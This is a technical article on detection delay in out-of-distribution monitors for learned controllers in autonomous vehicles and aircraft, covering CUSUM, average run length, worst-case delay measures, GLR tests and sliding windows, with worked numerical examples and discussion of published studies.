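# Detection Delay in Out-of-Distribution Monitoring of Autonomous Vehicles and Aircraft

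## What detection delay is and what it is measured against

Detection delay is the time between a change in a system's input data and the monitor's first alarm after the change. The idea comes from statistics and industrial quality control, where engineers watch a stream of measurements for the moment a process goes wrong. It matters for autonomous vehicles and aircraft because many of them rely on learned controllers, in which a trained neural network does the perception, the control or both.

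A learned controller processes a stream of frames, each of which is one sensor input, such as a camera image, that arrives at one time step. The controller was trained on a finite set of frames. Frames unlike those are out-of-distribution (OOD), and the controller's errors on them may be much larger than any its developers saw in testing. Engineers therefore run a monitor alongside the controller. The monitor gives each frame a score that is higher the less the frame resembles the training data, and it raises an alarm when the scores meet some rule. The alarm triggers a fallback, such as braking to a stop or handing over to a human.

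Cai and Koutsoukos (2020), in *Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, built a compact version of this arrangement in a driving simulator. A camera delivers 20 frames a second to a network that estimates the distance to a stopped car ahead, and a second learned component sets the braking force. They trained the distance network on 8,160 images with rain between 0 and 20 on a scale that runs to 100, and in that range its estimates were off by about half a metre. In one episode the rain climbed past 20, the error grew to almost 11 metres, and the car drove into the one in front. (The rain was purely visual. It did nothing to the tyres or the brakes.)

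Raising the alarm at the first strange-looking frame forces a choice between frequent false alarms and slow detection of moderate shifts. Suppose the monitor flags 1% of normal frames. At 20 frames a second, that produces 12 false alarms a minute, and a car that braked on each of them would be useless. To get down to one false alarm an hour, the monitor must flag only one normal frame in 72,000, and a threshold that strict misses nearly all frames from a moderate shift. Suppose also that the scores follow a bell curve, the frames are independent, and the shift raises the average score by one standard deviation. With the 1% threshold, about 9% of shifted frames trigger the alarm, and the average wait is 11 frames. With the hourly threshold, only about 0.07% do, and the average wait is about 1,400 frames, or 70 seconds.

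Statisticians call this frame-by-frame threshold a Shewhart chart. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) explains that the chart's weakness is that it ignores every frame before the current one. A monitor that pools evidence over several frames can do far better on shifts of this size, but the vehicle keeps moving while the monitor collects those frames.

### The timeline from shift to hazard

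The shift onset is the time step at which the input distribution changes. The controller may still cope with the first shifted frames. The first harmful error is the first output wrong enough to put the vehicle on course for a hazard, such as a collision or a runway excursion. The detection deadline is the latest time at which an alarm still lets the fallback prevent the hazard. If the hazard would occur at time $H$ and the fallback needs a time $w$ to work, the deadline is $H - w$.

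Here is an invented case, with a fallback that needs 3 seconds:

| Event | Symbol | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Shift onset | $\nu$ | 0 s |
| First harmful error | $e$ | 0.8 s |
| Alarm | $\tau$ | 1.5 s |
| Detection deadline | $H - w$ | 2.0 s |
| Hazard, if nothing intervenes | $H$ | 5.0 s |

The detection delay is $\tau - \nu$, or 1.5 seconds. The lead time, from the alarm to the moment the hazard would have occurred, is $H - \tau$, or 3.5 seconds. The fallback needs 3 seconds, so the alarm comes half a second before the deadline. If the obstacle were closer, so that the hazard would occur at 4 seconds, the deadline would be 1.0 second and the same monitor, with the same delay, would raise the alarm half a second late. A short delay on its own therefore proves little about safety, and a delay of ten seconds does no harm if the hazard is a minute away.

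The deadline can also fall before the first harmful error. This happens when the fallback needs more time than there is between that error and the hazard, and in that case a monitor that detects only visible mistakes is always too late.

Researchers in other fields use much the same rule. *Horizon-Aware Early Event Prediction for Tokamak Disruption Alarms* (2026), which concerns fusion reactors, sets the deadline at the time of the disruption minus a required lead time. Only alarms raised by then count as detections. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a framework for robots and other machines with learned components, has designers assign a required response, and a deadline for it, to every condition they monitor.

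The deadline depends on the fallback as much as on the situation. The clearest measurements come from simulated robot arms. *RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) saved the state of the simulation at regular checkpoints, restarted it from each one with different responses, and looked for the latest checkpoint from which the robot still had at least an even chance of finishing its task. In one set of 66 failures, only 14 had such a checkpoint if the robot simply carried on. Adding a scripted recovery manoeuvre raised the number to 34. In the other 32, by a deliberately cautious estimate, neither response gave the robot an even chance from any checkpoint, so a faster monitor would not have helped without a better fallback.

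The meaning of "early" in published claims about alarms depends on what the alarm is measured against. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, notes that lead time is meaningful only when both the alarm and a specific failure event have been identified. In *Streaming Failure Forecasting* (2026), another robotics paper, "early" means before the shortest time in which the robot had ever succeeded at the task. By that definition, its monitor alarms early on 48% of failing episodes in one test suite, compared with 39% for a version that does not keep learning. The paper acknowledges that this measure does not show whether anyone could still have averted the failure when the alarm was raised.

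### Where the time goes

The time from shift onset to a safe vehicle has four parts:

$$t_{\text{total}} = t_{\text{sensing}} + t_{\text{computing}} + t_{\text{evidence}} + t_{\text{acting}}$$

The fallback works only if this total is at most $H - \nu$. Sensing is the time a camera takes to expose and transmit an image. Acting covers everything after the alarm, when control switches over, the brakes build up force, or a human looks up and takes the wheel. The statistical theory of detection covers only the third part, usually measured in frames.

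A monitor falls behind if it takes longer to process a frame than the next frame takes to arrive. Cai and Koutsoukos timed two detectors, one of which uses a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then rebuilds it. This detector scores each frame by how badly the rebuilt copies match the original. With 20 copies per frame, it took a median of 75 milliseconds, while a new frame arrived every 50. Cai and Koutsoukos write that their execution times are much smaller than the frame period, which is wrong for this setting. A monitor that processed every frame would fall 25 milliseconds further behind with each one, and after 100 frames it would be processing images two and a half seconds old.

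Their other detector maps each image to a point and scores it by its distance from the centre of the training data. This took 2.2 milliseconds, but in the detector's best setting without a false alarm in 108 normal episodes, the average detection delay was 13.3 frames, or about 0.66 seconds, roughly 300 times the computing time. A monitor can run in real time, keeping up with the camera, and still alarm late because it has not processed enough shifted frames. *Combining Switching Mechanism with Re-Initialization and Anomaly Detection* (2024) models control systems under attack with a separate term for the time the detector needs to accumulate data.

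### Average and worst-case delay

Delay varies from run to run because noise sometimes makes the shift easier to detect and sometimes hides it. Xie and colleagues illustrate this with measurements whose average moves by a tenth of a standard deviation at sample 500, a change too small to see by eye. They apply CUSUM, a test that accumulates evidence for a change and resets to zero whenever the total turns negative. In their example run, it raises an alarm 60 samples after the change. With half the threshold, it would have detected the change sooner, but it would first have raised a false alarm at sample 112.

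A single run therefore settles little, and the theory works with averages. Write $\mathbb{E}_\nu$ for the average over runs in which the shift begins at frame $\nu$. The average delay for that onset is

$$\mathbb{E}_\nu[\tau - \nu \mid \tau \ge \nu],$$

where the condition leaves out runs in which the monitor had already alarmed. The trouble is that nobody knows $\nu$ in advance, and no method minimises this quantity for every possible $\nu$ at once under a fixed limit on false alarms, as *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of the statistician Gary Lorden's work, explains. Theorists take the worst case instead, in one of two versions. Moshe Pollak's takes the worst onset time and averages over what the monitor saw before it:

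$$\text{CADD}(\tau) = \sup_{\nu \ge 1} \mathbb{E}_\nu[\tau - \nu \mid \tau \ge \nu].$$

Lorden's, from 1971, also assumes the least favourable history:

$$\text{WADD}(\tau) = \sup_{\nu \ge 1}\, \operatorname{ess\,sup}\, \mathbb{E}_\nu\big[(\tau - \nu)^+ \mid X_1, \dots, X_{\nu-1}\big].$$

The $X$s are the frames before the shift, "ess sup" means the worst history apart from those with zero probability, and the plus sign turns negative values into zero. If a car enters a tunnel just after a run of frames that looked especially normal, a monitor that averages recent scores needs enough tunnel frames to outweigh the earlier ones. Pollak's measure averages over all possible histories, including this one, while Lorden's takes the worst, so Lorden's is never smaller. For CUSUM the two are equal, because the delay is longest when the running total is at zero at the time of the shift, and the total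 starts at zero.

Which measure suits a vehicle depends on the source of the shift. *A Numerical Approach to Performance Analysis of Quickest Change-Point Detection Procedures* (2009) notes that Pollak's measure assumes this source is independent of the observations. Rain fits that assumption well enough. Lorden's measure is safer when the source depends on the observations, as when an attacker watches the traffic and picks the moment, or when a controller's own bad steering brings an unfamiliar view into the camera.

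Some papers give an alarm on the first shifted frame a delay of zero and others a delay of one frame, a difference of 50 milliseconds at 20 frames a second. The more serious difference is in how papers treat shifts or failures that the monitor misses. *Progress Probes $P^2$* (2026) averages the detection time over detected failures only, while *ReAP* (2026) gives each missed failure the worst possible value. Under the first rule, a monitor that detects only the ten easiest failures out of a hundred, each within three frames, has an average detection time of at most three frames.

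### Counting false alarms

The standard measure on the other side of the ledger is the average run length, or ARL, the expected time to the first alarm when no shift ever occurs:

$$\text{ARL}(\tau) = \mathbb{E}_\infty[\tau].$$

The infinity sign means that the shift never occurs. The 1% frame-by-frame threshold has an ARL of 100 frames, or five seconds. One false alarm an hour corresponds to an ARL of 72,000 frames.

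An ARL can mislead because it is an average. *State-of-the-Art in Sequential Change-Point Detection* (2011) accepts it as a full description of the risk only if the waiting time for a false alarm has a roughly geometric distribution, meaning that the chance of a false alarm is about the same at every step. In that case, an ARL of one hour implies a false alarm on about 15% of ten-minute drives. But a monitor that misfires within the first minute on half of all drives, and almost never afterwards, could have the same ARL. The same review describes an alternative measure, the probability of a false alarm within a window of a given length.

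Huang and Veeravalli (2024), in *High Probability Latency Quickest Change Detection over a Finite Horizon*, make the window the whole period of operation, which for a vehicle could be one trip of $T$ frames. They require

$$\mathbb{P}_\infty(\tau \le T) \le \delta_F$$

for some small $\delta_F$. CUSUM with a constant threshold cannot meet this for trips of any length, because its chance of a false alarm approaches certainty as the trip grows. If the threshold rises with the logarithm of time, the chance stays below $\delta_F$ however long the trip lasts. That gives the strictest measure in common use, the probability of ever raising a false alarm, $\mathbb{P}_\infty(\tau < \infty)$.

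The strict guarantee can make a monitor's expected delay infinite. *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (Saha and Ramdas, 2026) studies monitors that get no fixed description of normal data. For such a monitor, a drive that has been rainy from the first frame counts as normal, so the monitor must have a good chance of never raising an alarm during it. If the rain starts later, the monitor still has a positive probability of never alarming, which makes its expected delay infinite. Saha and Ramdas therefore state their results as delays that hold with high probability. This problem need not apply to a monitor that uses a fixed set of training frames as its reference, because rain can then count as abnormal from the start.

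Papers define the false-alarm rate in different ways. Xie and colleagues define it as one divided by the ARL. *Deceptive Risk Minimization* (Majumdar, 2025) defines it as the worst-case probability of ever raising a false alarm. Robotics papers tend to use it for the share of successful episodes that the monitor interrupts. A 1% false-alarm rate can therefore mean a false alarm every five seconds or at most a 1% chance of one over the monitor's entire lifetime. Even the per-episode rate may need to be very low. When Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues evaluated a fallback that stops the robot and restarts the task, a perfect detector could interrupt only 2.0 to 3.3% of successful episodes before it did more harm than good.

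### The probability of missing the deadline

Suppose the deadline leaves $d$ frames after the onset in which an alarm is still useful. The number that matters most for safety is then

$$\mathbb{P}_\nu(\tau \ge \nu + d \mid \tau \ge \nu),$$

the probability that the alarm comes too late or never. Average delay can point the wrong way here. Take a monitor that always alarms after 20 frames, and another that alarms after 5 frames nine times out of ten and after 100 frames otherwise. The second has the better average, 14.5 frames. With a deadline at 40 frames the first never misses and the second misses one shift in ten.

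Tajer and Heydari (2026), in *Probability-Maximizing Change Detection*, build their theory on this kind of scoring. An alarm at any point within the allowed window is a success, and a later one is a miss. When the window is a single frame long, the best test is the Shewhart chart, the same frame-by-frame threshold that does badly on average delay. With a longer window, the best test pools the evidence from the most recent $d$ frames. These exact results assume independent frames and full knowledge of both the normal and the shifted distribution, neither of which a road vehicle has. The value of $d$ also changes with speed and distance, so no single value applies to a whole drive.

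A higher threshold makes false alarms rarer and missed deadlines more frequent. *OT-DETECT* (2026), which studies attacks on control systems, derives a guarantee for each and finds that meeting both guarantees requires a longer detection window when the signal is weak.

### Four awkward cases

All these definitions assume that a shift has a clear beginning, and most assume that it lasts. An abrupt shift, such as driving into a long tunnel, fits. Rain that thickens over several seconds is a gradual shift and does not. In the simulations of Cai and Koutsoukos the rain starts to increase at a random frame between 10 and 30, but they place the onset where it passes 20, the edge of the training range. Given the slopes and starting values they used, the second point comes between one and five seconds after the first. Their average delays run from 12 to 21 frames, counted from the later point. Counted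 from the first extra raindrop, every one of those averages would be at least 20 frames longer. Neither choice is wrong. The first marks a change in the input stream, the second marks departure from the training data, and one could also argue for the moment the distance estimate goes bad. What a reader can't do is compare delays from studies that chose differently. (Gradual loss of visibility is no simulator curiosity: reduced visibility is at issue in the US investigation of Tesla's degradation detection.)

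A tunnel that ends before the monitor raises an alarm is an example of a transient shift. At 25 metres a second, a car clears a 20-metre underpass in 16 frames, so a monitor that needs 20 frames raises the alarm after the car is back in daylight, using evidence from the underpass. The alarm is not false, because a shift did occur. It may not be late either, because if the controller swerved in the dark, the collision could still be ahead and the fallback could still prevent it. If the controller held its lane, the car brakes unnecessarily. The theory offers little help here, because Tajer and Heydari assume that every shift lasts at least as long as the detection window.

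The definitions also handle inputs that are unfamiliar but harmless badly. In one normal episode, a speed-limit sign came into view that Cai and Koutsoukos's autoencoder could not rebuild accurately. The score rose, then fell again once the car had passed. If it had crossed the threshold, the alarm would have correctly flagged an unfamiliar image but would not have helped the driver. In their test with misleading lines painted on the road, the detectors flagged all 105 attacks, although only 69 led to a crash. Majumdar gives the example of a robot that works reliably through changes of lighting and backdrop, while a shift detector that watches raw images reacts strongly to a new table colour. These cases can fairly be called "nuisance alarms", as distinct from false alarms, which come before any shift. Nuisance alarms are hard to tell from successful ones, because a fallback that works also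 removes the evidence that it was necessary. *Physical AI* points out that preventing a failure does not by itself make the alarm false. Researchers can rerun the episode without the fallback in a simulator, but not on a road.

The last case is an alarm that comes just before the labelled onset, say with the rain at 19. Strict counting makes it a false alarm, Lorden's formula gives it a delay of zero, and Pollak's drops the run from the average. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026), on robot failures, uses a signed lag that gives the monitor credit for early alarms, measured from an onset labelled by a language model. Cai and Koutsoukos report false positives only for the 108 episodes in which the rain stayed below 20, and they give no rule for an alarm raised after the rain starts to increase but before it reaches 20. Scoring against the deadline solves part of the problem, since an alarm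 at 19 is early enough if the rain goes on to blind the controller. But in some of Cai and Koutsoukos's episodes the rain levels off below 20 and the car stops safely, and the frames up to the alarm could be the same in either case.

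## How much delay a low false-alarm rate costs

When both methods are set to one false alarm an hour, CUSUM detects a shift of one standard deviation in about 22 frames on average, compared with about 1,400 for the frame-by-frame threshold. CUSUM is faster because it accumulates evidence across frames, while the threshold tests each frame separately.

### From Wald's test to CUSUM

Wald's problem had no change in it. All the frames come from one of two known distributions, a normal one with density $f_0$ or a shifted one with density $f_1$, and the tester wants to find out which, using as few frames as possible. (For a monitor, these are the distributions of the scores.) Each score $X_t$ contributes its log-likelihood ratio,

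$$Z_t = \ln \frac{f_1(X_t)}{f_0(X_t)},$$

which is positive when the score is more probable under the shifted distribution. The unit is the nat. Three nats mean that the score is about 20 times as probable under the shifted distribution as under the normal one. The tester keeps a running total and stops when it rises above an upper threshold, which means "shifted", or falls below a lower one, which means "normal".

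Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz proved in 1948 that no other test with error probabilities as low needs fewer frames on average, whether the frames are normal or shifted. *Beyond boundaries* calls this extraordinary, since one might expect a test that is fastest on shifted data to be slower on normal data. The proof assumes that the frames are independent.

The stream that a vehicle's monitor checks starts out normal and may change at any frame. The monitor never needs to declare the stream normal and stop, so the lower threshold is unnecessary. Because the change could begin at any frame, the monitor should in principle start a new one-sided test at every frame and raise an alarm as soon as any test reaches the upper threshold $h$.

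That sounds like thousands of running totals, but the monitor needs only the largest. Once a test's total has fallen below zero, a test that starts now, from zero, will always have the higher total, because both add the same $Z_t$ from here on. The monitor can therefore drop the old test and keep a single number:

$$W_n = \max(0,\; W_{n-1} + Z_n), \qquad W_0 = 0,$$

with an alarm when $W_n \ge h$. This is CUSUM, which E. S. Page of the University of Cambridge published in 1954. If the scores follow a bell curve and the shift raises their average by one standard deviation, then $Z_t$ is just the score, in standard deviations from normal, minus one half. Scores of 0.3, 1.9, −0.4 and 1.2 take the total to 0, 1.4, 0.5 and 1.2.

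### Why the cost is logarithmic

On normal frames, each one-sided test has at most an $e^{-h}$ chance of raising a false alarm, however long it runs. Every sequence of frames that takes the test's total to $h$ is at least $e^h$ times as probable under the shifted distribution as under the normal one. The probabilities of all these sequences add up to at most 1 under the shifted distribution, so they add up to at most $e^{-h}$ under the normal one.

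CUSUM starts one such test per frame. If the monitor restarts from zero after each false alarm, each false alarm comes from a different test, and in the long run at most a fraction $e^{-h}$ of the tests produce one. The average gap between false alarms is thus at least $e^h$ frames, so setting $h = \ln \gamma$ guarantees an ARL of at least $\gamma$ frames. More generally, Lorden (1971) proved in *Procedures for reacting to a change in distribution* that any one-sided test with a false-alarm probability of at most $\alpha$ can be turned into a change detector with an ARL of at least $1/\alpha$.

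Once the shift begins, the average of $Z_t$ is the KL divergence between the shifted and normal distributions:

$$D = \mathbb{E}_{f_1}\!\left[\ln \frac{f_1(X)}{f_0(X)}\right].$$

Before the shift the average is negative, so the total keeps dropping back to zero. Afterwards it climbs by about $D$ nats a frame, and to reach the threshold it needs

$$\text{delay} \approx \frac{\ln(\text{ARL})}{D} \text{ frames.}$$

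Because the threshold grows with the logarithm of the ARL, false alarms can be made much rarer with little added delay. Raising the ARL tenfold always adds 2.3 nats to the threshold, whether from one minute to ten or from a month to ten months. Xie and colleagues plot this trade-off for a shift of 0.75 standard deviations, for which $D$ is 0.28 nats. The curve is close to a straight line with slope $1/D$, so each tenfold cut in false alarms adds about 8 frames of delay.

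### How much a better test could gain

Very little, if the assumptions hold. Lorden proved that for any procedure with an ARL of at least $\gamma$,

$$\text{WADD}(\tau) \ge \frac{\ln \gamma}{D}\,(1 + o(1)) \quad \text{as } \gamma \to \infty,$$

where WADD is his worst-case delay and $o(1)$ is a term that shrinks to zero as false alarms become rarer. Tze Leung Lai later proved the same bound for Pollak's less pessimistic measure. *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (2026), a recent survey, still uses these bounds to define what counts as asymptotically optimal.

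The assumptions are strong. The normal frames must all come from one distribution and the shifted frames from another, the frames must be independent, the shift must be abrupt and permanent, and $D$ must be positive and finite. *Quickest Change Detection* (2012) explains that Lai's theory also covers dependent data, with $D$ replaced by the long-run rate at which evidence accumulates. Correlation between camera frames usually makes this rate lower than a calculation that assumes independence would give.

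CUSUM reaches the bound to leading order. Moustakides (1986) showed in *Optimal Stopping Times for Detecting Changes in Distributions* that when the threshold is set so that CUSUM's ARL is exactly $\gamma$, no procedure with an ARL of at least $\gamma$ has a smaller worst-case delay by Lorden's measure. This holds for every $\gamma$, not just very large ones, but it again requires independent frames and full knowledge of both distributions.

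CUSUM is not exactly optimal by Pollak's measure. The Shiryaev–Roberts procedure adds up the likelihood ratios for all possible onsets, whereas CUSUM keeps only the largest. *Beyond boundaries* cites a comparison in which CUSUM was faster for early shifts and Shiryaev–Roberts was faster for late ones. The leading term of the detection delay is $\ln(\text{ARL})/D$ for both, so switching gains little.

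Liu, Prinster and Orabona (2026) prove in *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* that if the probability of ever raising a false alarm is capped, the delay must grow with the logarithm of the time before the shift, even if the distributions before and after the shift are known. Test martingales give this stricter guarantee, so their delay must grow this way too.

These bounds apply to the camera images themselves only if the monitor uses all the information in them. $D$ measures how far the shift moves the distribution of the scores, so two scores computed from the same images can have very different values of $D$. If a score hardly responds to the shift, no rule for accumulating evidence can make up for it.

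### The trade-off at motorway speed

If a car's camera delivers 20 frames a second, one false alarm per 10 hours is an ARL of 720,000 frames, and $\ln 720{,}000$ is 13.5 nats. For normally distributed scores, a shift of $\delta$ standard deviations has $D = \delta^2/2$, so a shift of one standard deviation gives 0.5 nats a frame. The delay is therefore about $13.5/0.5 = 27$ frames, or 1.35 seconds. At 26.9 metres a second (about 97 km/h), the car travels 36 metres in that time.

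One false alarm per 1,000 hours needs 18.1 nats, and the delay rises to about 36 frames. False alarms become a hundred times rarer for an extra half-second. Halving the shift is far more expensive:

| Shift (standard deviations) | Nats per frame | Delay at one false alarm per 10 hours | Delay at one per 1,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.0 | 7 frames, 0.3 s, 9 m | 9 frames, 0.5 s, 12 m |
| 1 | 0.5 | 27 frames, 1.35 s, 36 m | 36 frames, 1.8 s, 49 m |
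| 0.5 | 0.125 | 108 frames, 5.4 s, 145 m | 145 frames, 7.2 s, 195 m |
| 0.25 | 0.031 | 432 frames, 22 s, 581 m | 579 frames, 29 s, 779 m |

Each row has a quarter of the evidence per frame of the row above, so its delay is four times as long. Moving from the third column to the fourth lengthens the delay by only a third. An engineer who wants faster alarms should therefore look for a better detection score before trying to negotiate a looser limit on false alarms.

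The rule $h = \ln(\text{ARL})$ sets the threshold higher than needed. By David Siegmund's standard approximation, a threshold of 13.5 nats in the one-standard-deviation example gives a false alarm about every 64 hours instead of the intended 10. Lowering the threshold to 11.6 nats gives the intended 10 hours and cuts the average delay from 27 frames to about 24.

More importantly, these delays are averages. In the same example, at 13.5 nats, the delay has a standard deviation of about 10 frames, and roughly one run in 25 takes longer than 48 frames, or 2.4 seconds. If the detection deadline were set at the average delay, the monitor would meet it in only slightly more than half of runs.

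Mei (2006), in *Sequential Change-Point Detection When Unknown Parameters Are Present in the Pre-Change Distribution*, turns the problem round, fixing the delay and then minimising the frequency of false alarms. This is closer to the position of a vehicle with a deadline. If the average delay for a one-standard-deviation shift may be one second, the threshold can be about 10 nats, which guarantees at least 18 minutes between false alarms on average. For a shift half that size, the same second allows only 2.5 nats, and the guarantee drops to 12 frames. (The true figure would be about 7 seconds, which is no more use on a road.)

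### When the shifted distribution is unknown

CUSUM needs the score distribution after a shift, $f_1$, as well as the distribution under normal conditions, $f_0$. Developers can estimate $f_0$ from held-out training data, but $f_1$ is harder to estimate because rain, glare and a dirty lens may move the scores by different amounts, and developers will not foresee every shift.

Tuning CUSUM for too large a shift can delay the alarm much more than tuning it for too small a shift. Suppose an engineer tunes it for a shift of one standard deviation, with the threshold at 13.5 nats, and the real shift is a quarter of that. Each shifted frame then adds an average of 0.25 − 0.5 = −0.25 nats to the total. The total keeps falling back to zero, as it does on normal data, and the alarm sounds only when noise happens to push it over the threshold. By Siegmund's approximation this takes about 12,000 frames,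 or ten minutes, where a correctly tuned CUSUM would take about 22 seconds. If the engineer instead tunes for half a standard deviation and the real shift is one standard deviation, the delay is 36 frames, 9 more than the best possible. With a single CUSUM, it therefore makes sense to tune for the smallest shift that matters.

The generalized likelihood ratio (GLR) test avoids the guess by fitting the shift to the data. Write $\theta$ for the unknown size or type of shift. At each frame the monitor computes

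$$G_n = \max_{k \le n}\; \sup_{\theta}\; \sum_{t=k}^{n} \ln \frac{f_\theta(X_t)}{f_0(X_t)},$$

where $k$ runs over the possible onsets. For bell-curve scores the best-fitting shift over any stretch of frames is simply the average score in that stretch, in standard deviations from normal. If $m$ frames have an average of $\bar{x}$, the evidence is $m\bar{x}^2/2$ nats. Ten frames that average one standard deviation supply 5 nats, and so do forty that average half of one. The monitor takes the largest value over all stretches that end at the current frame.

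This freedom to fit has a price, because noise gets more chances to resemble some shift or other. Lorden showed that the probability of a false alarm from one such test is at most

$$e^{-h}\left(1 + \frac{h}{D_{\min}}\right),$$

where $D_{\min}$ is the evidence per frame from the weakest shift that the test covers. If the weakest is half a standard deviation, the guarantee of one false alarm per 10 hours needs a threshold of 18.5 nats instead of 13.5. The delay for a one-standard-deviation shift goes from 27 frames to 37, about what a hundredfold cut in false alarms would cost.

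*Beyond boundaries* describes this inequality as too pessimistic in most cases. A sharper approximation replaces the bracket with a constant times $\sqrt{h}$. If that constant is near 1, not knowing the shift requires about 1.3 nats of extra evidence, or three more frames, but the approximation has no guarantee. By either estimate, the extra evidence grows much more slowly than $\ln(\text{ARL})$, so as false alarms become rarer, the GLR test's delay approaches Lorden's bound for every shift size the test covers.

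The GLR test's heavier computation is a more serious drawback. CUSUM updates one number per frame, whereas the GLR test generally has to re-evaluate every possible onset, of which there are 72,000 after an hour at 20 frames a second. The window-limited form, whose theory Lai developed, checks only onsets within a fixed number of recent frames. Xie and colleagues report that it can remain asymptotically optimal if the window length suits the false-alarm requirement. The window has to be long enough to accumulate the evidence needed for an alarm. A shift of half a standard deviation takes about 148 frames to reach a threshold of 18.5 nats, and a 40-frame window collects only about 5 nats from it on average.

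A mixture test handles an unknown shift by averaging the likelihood over possible shifts, with weights chosen beforehand. Lorden and Pollak proposed adaptive versions of CUSUM and Shiryaev–Roberts, which estimate the shift from earlier frames and use that estimate to score the new one. These need less computation than the GLR test. Robust tests take a set of plausible normal and shifted distributions and build CUSUM for the least favourable pair.

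### Gradual shifts

Fog usually builds up over many frames. When a shift is gradual, the first shifted frames look almost normal and provide almost no evidence, so $D$ is no longer constant. The delay lasts until the total evidence from the shifted frames reaches the threshold.

Suppose the average score rises steadily and reaches one standard deviation after 100 frames, or 5 seconds. At frame $t$ the shift is $0.01t$ standard deviations, and the evidence from that frame is $(0.01t)^2/2$ nats. After $d$ frames the total is about

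$$\frac{(0.01)^2\, d^3}{6} \text{ nats,}$$

which reaches 13.5 nats at 93 frames. The car has gone 125 metres by then, compared with 36 for the abrupt shift. The first half of the wait supplies only an eighth of the evidence.

Because of the cube, the false-alarm limit also affects the delay even less than before. Going from one false alarm per 10 hours to one per 1,000 lengthens the delay by 10%, to 103 frames, while halving the speed at which the shift builds lengthens it by 59%. The 93-frame delay assumes a monitor that knows the shape of the ramp, but knowing the shape shortens the delay only slightly here. Ordinary CUSUM, tuned for a shift of one standard deviation, accumulates almost nothing until the shift passes half that size at frame 50, but still raises its alarm at around frame 100. CUSUM does much worse when the ramp levels off below half the shift it was tuned for, because its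 total then never starts to climb.

Xie and colleagues describe Dynamic CUSUM, a method for shifts that develop in stages. It treats the shift as a sequence of phases, each with its own distribution, and takes the maximum over the onset and the lengths of the phases. The lengths can be unknown, and a recursion keeps the amount of computation low. The method is asymptotically optimal under certain conditions, but it needs a distribution for each phase, so it suits a power-grid fault with known stages better than weather.

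### A comparison with theory on frozen world models

Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ACTUS How Uncertain Is My Action?*, compared measured delays with an accumulated-evidence formula of this kind. They used world models, neural networks that predict a compressed form of the next camera image from recent images and the robot's next command. The models' weights stayed fixed after training. The shifts were faults in how the robot carried out commands, such as rotating every movement by up to 45 degrees or scaling it to as little as half the intended size. The weather and lighting stayed the same, so the study did not test unfamiliar images, although the monitor did detect the faults through the camera.

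At each step, the monitor compares the predicted image with the real one and keeps only the part of the error that such a fault could produce. A GLR test then searches over possible onset times, using a threshold adjusted for how many it tries. Li and colleagues predict the delay by adding up the information each step carries about the fault until the total reaches the threshold. The amount of information can vary from step to step. For instance, a robot that hardly moves reveals little about a rotated axis.

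The detection experiments covered 254 faults across three simulated tasks. The delay measurements came from running the test on streams of shifted episodes at a 5% false-alarm rate and recording the step of the first alarm. The rank correlation between measured and predicted delay was at least 0.95 in every task.

The perfect rank correlation is good evidence that accumulated information determines which faults take longest to detect. It is weaker evidence for the predicted number of steps, because a rank correlation compares only the order. If every measured delay had been double its prediction, the correlation would still have been perfect. The false-alarm setting is also loose. A single one-sided test with a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm needs 3 nats, compared with 13.5 for one false alarm in 10 hours of driving. The faults were also usually present from the first step, so these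 runs provide little evidence about a shift that follows hours of normal operation.

Li and colleagues also tested faults that drifted, decayed or jumped partway through an episode. They report alarm times for only one task, a block-pushing task called PushT. On that task, the alarm came no later than predicted for every pattern of change, and it never went off without a fault. This supports using accumulated evidence to detect gradual shifts, though the details of these runs are in a supplement that they will release only after the paper is accepted.

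In the experiments where the alarm also triggered a correction, the alarm usually came almost immediately. The correction took effect from the earliest possible planning step in 86 of 90 groups of episodes on PushT, and in 43 of 60 on a harder task with a simulated robot arm. But each group pooled evidence from 50 episodes with the same fault, which divides the delay by 50 according to the paper's formula. A single car in fog can't pool evidence this way. On the harder task, even delaying the correction from the first planning step to the fourth lowered the success rate from 43.2% to 41.0%.

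The study's results also depended heavily on the score. On the weakest faults, a monitor that used the total prediction error did about as well as chance at telling shifted windows from normal ones, because most of that error came from the model's own inaccuracy. Part of this inaccuracy persists through an episode or a whole recording session and resembles a small fault, so Li and colleagues had to raise their thresholds to allow for it. They also prove that if a fault is smaller than the normal variation between sessions, no amount of data from one session will reveal it. The estimate $\ln(\text{ARL})/D$ is then too optimistic, because it assumes that evidence keeps accumulating at the same rate. Comparing with fault-free data from the same session removes this limit. For a car, that would require a stretch of driving known to be normal at the start of each trip.

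## Sliding windows and the choice of their length

A sliding window needs only normal data, whereas CUSUM needs a model of the shifted scores, which developers rarely have. The monitor keeps the last $w$ frames, measures how much they differ as a group from a reference set of normal frames, and raises an alarm when the difference exceeds a threshold. When a new frame arrives, the monitor drops the oldest one and repeats the test. Choosing $w$ is difficult because the best length depends on the size of the shift, which is not known in advance.

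### Comparing a window with reference data

The simplest test averages the scores in the window. If in-distribution scores are independent with mean zero and standard deviation one, the mean of $w$ scores has a standard error of $1/\sqrt{w}$. A threshold of $z/\sqrt{w}$ therefore flags any window whose mean is more than $z$ standard errors above zero. The test misses shifts that spread the scores out without changing their mean.

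The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test compares whole distributions. For every value $x$, the monitor computes the share of window scores at or below $x$ and the same share for the reference scores, and takes the largest gap:

$$D_{\text{KS}} = \sup_x \left| F_{\text{window}}(x) - F_{\text{reference}}(x) \right|.$$

The result is 0 for identical sets of scores and 1 for sets that do not overlap. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) uses a reference that is fixed after an initial calibration period. KSWIN, a common variant, takes its reference from the older part of the window. This avoids the calibration period, but in slowly thickening fog the reference soon contains fog too, and the difference between it and the recent scores may never become large.

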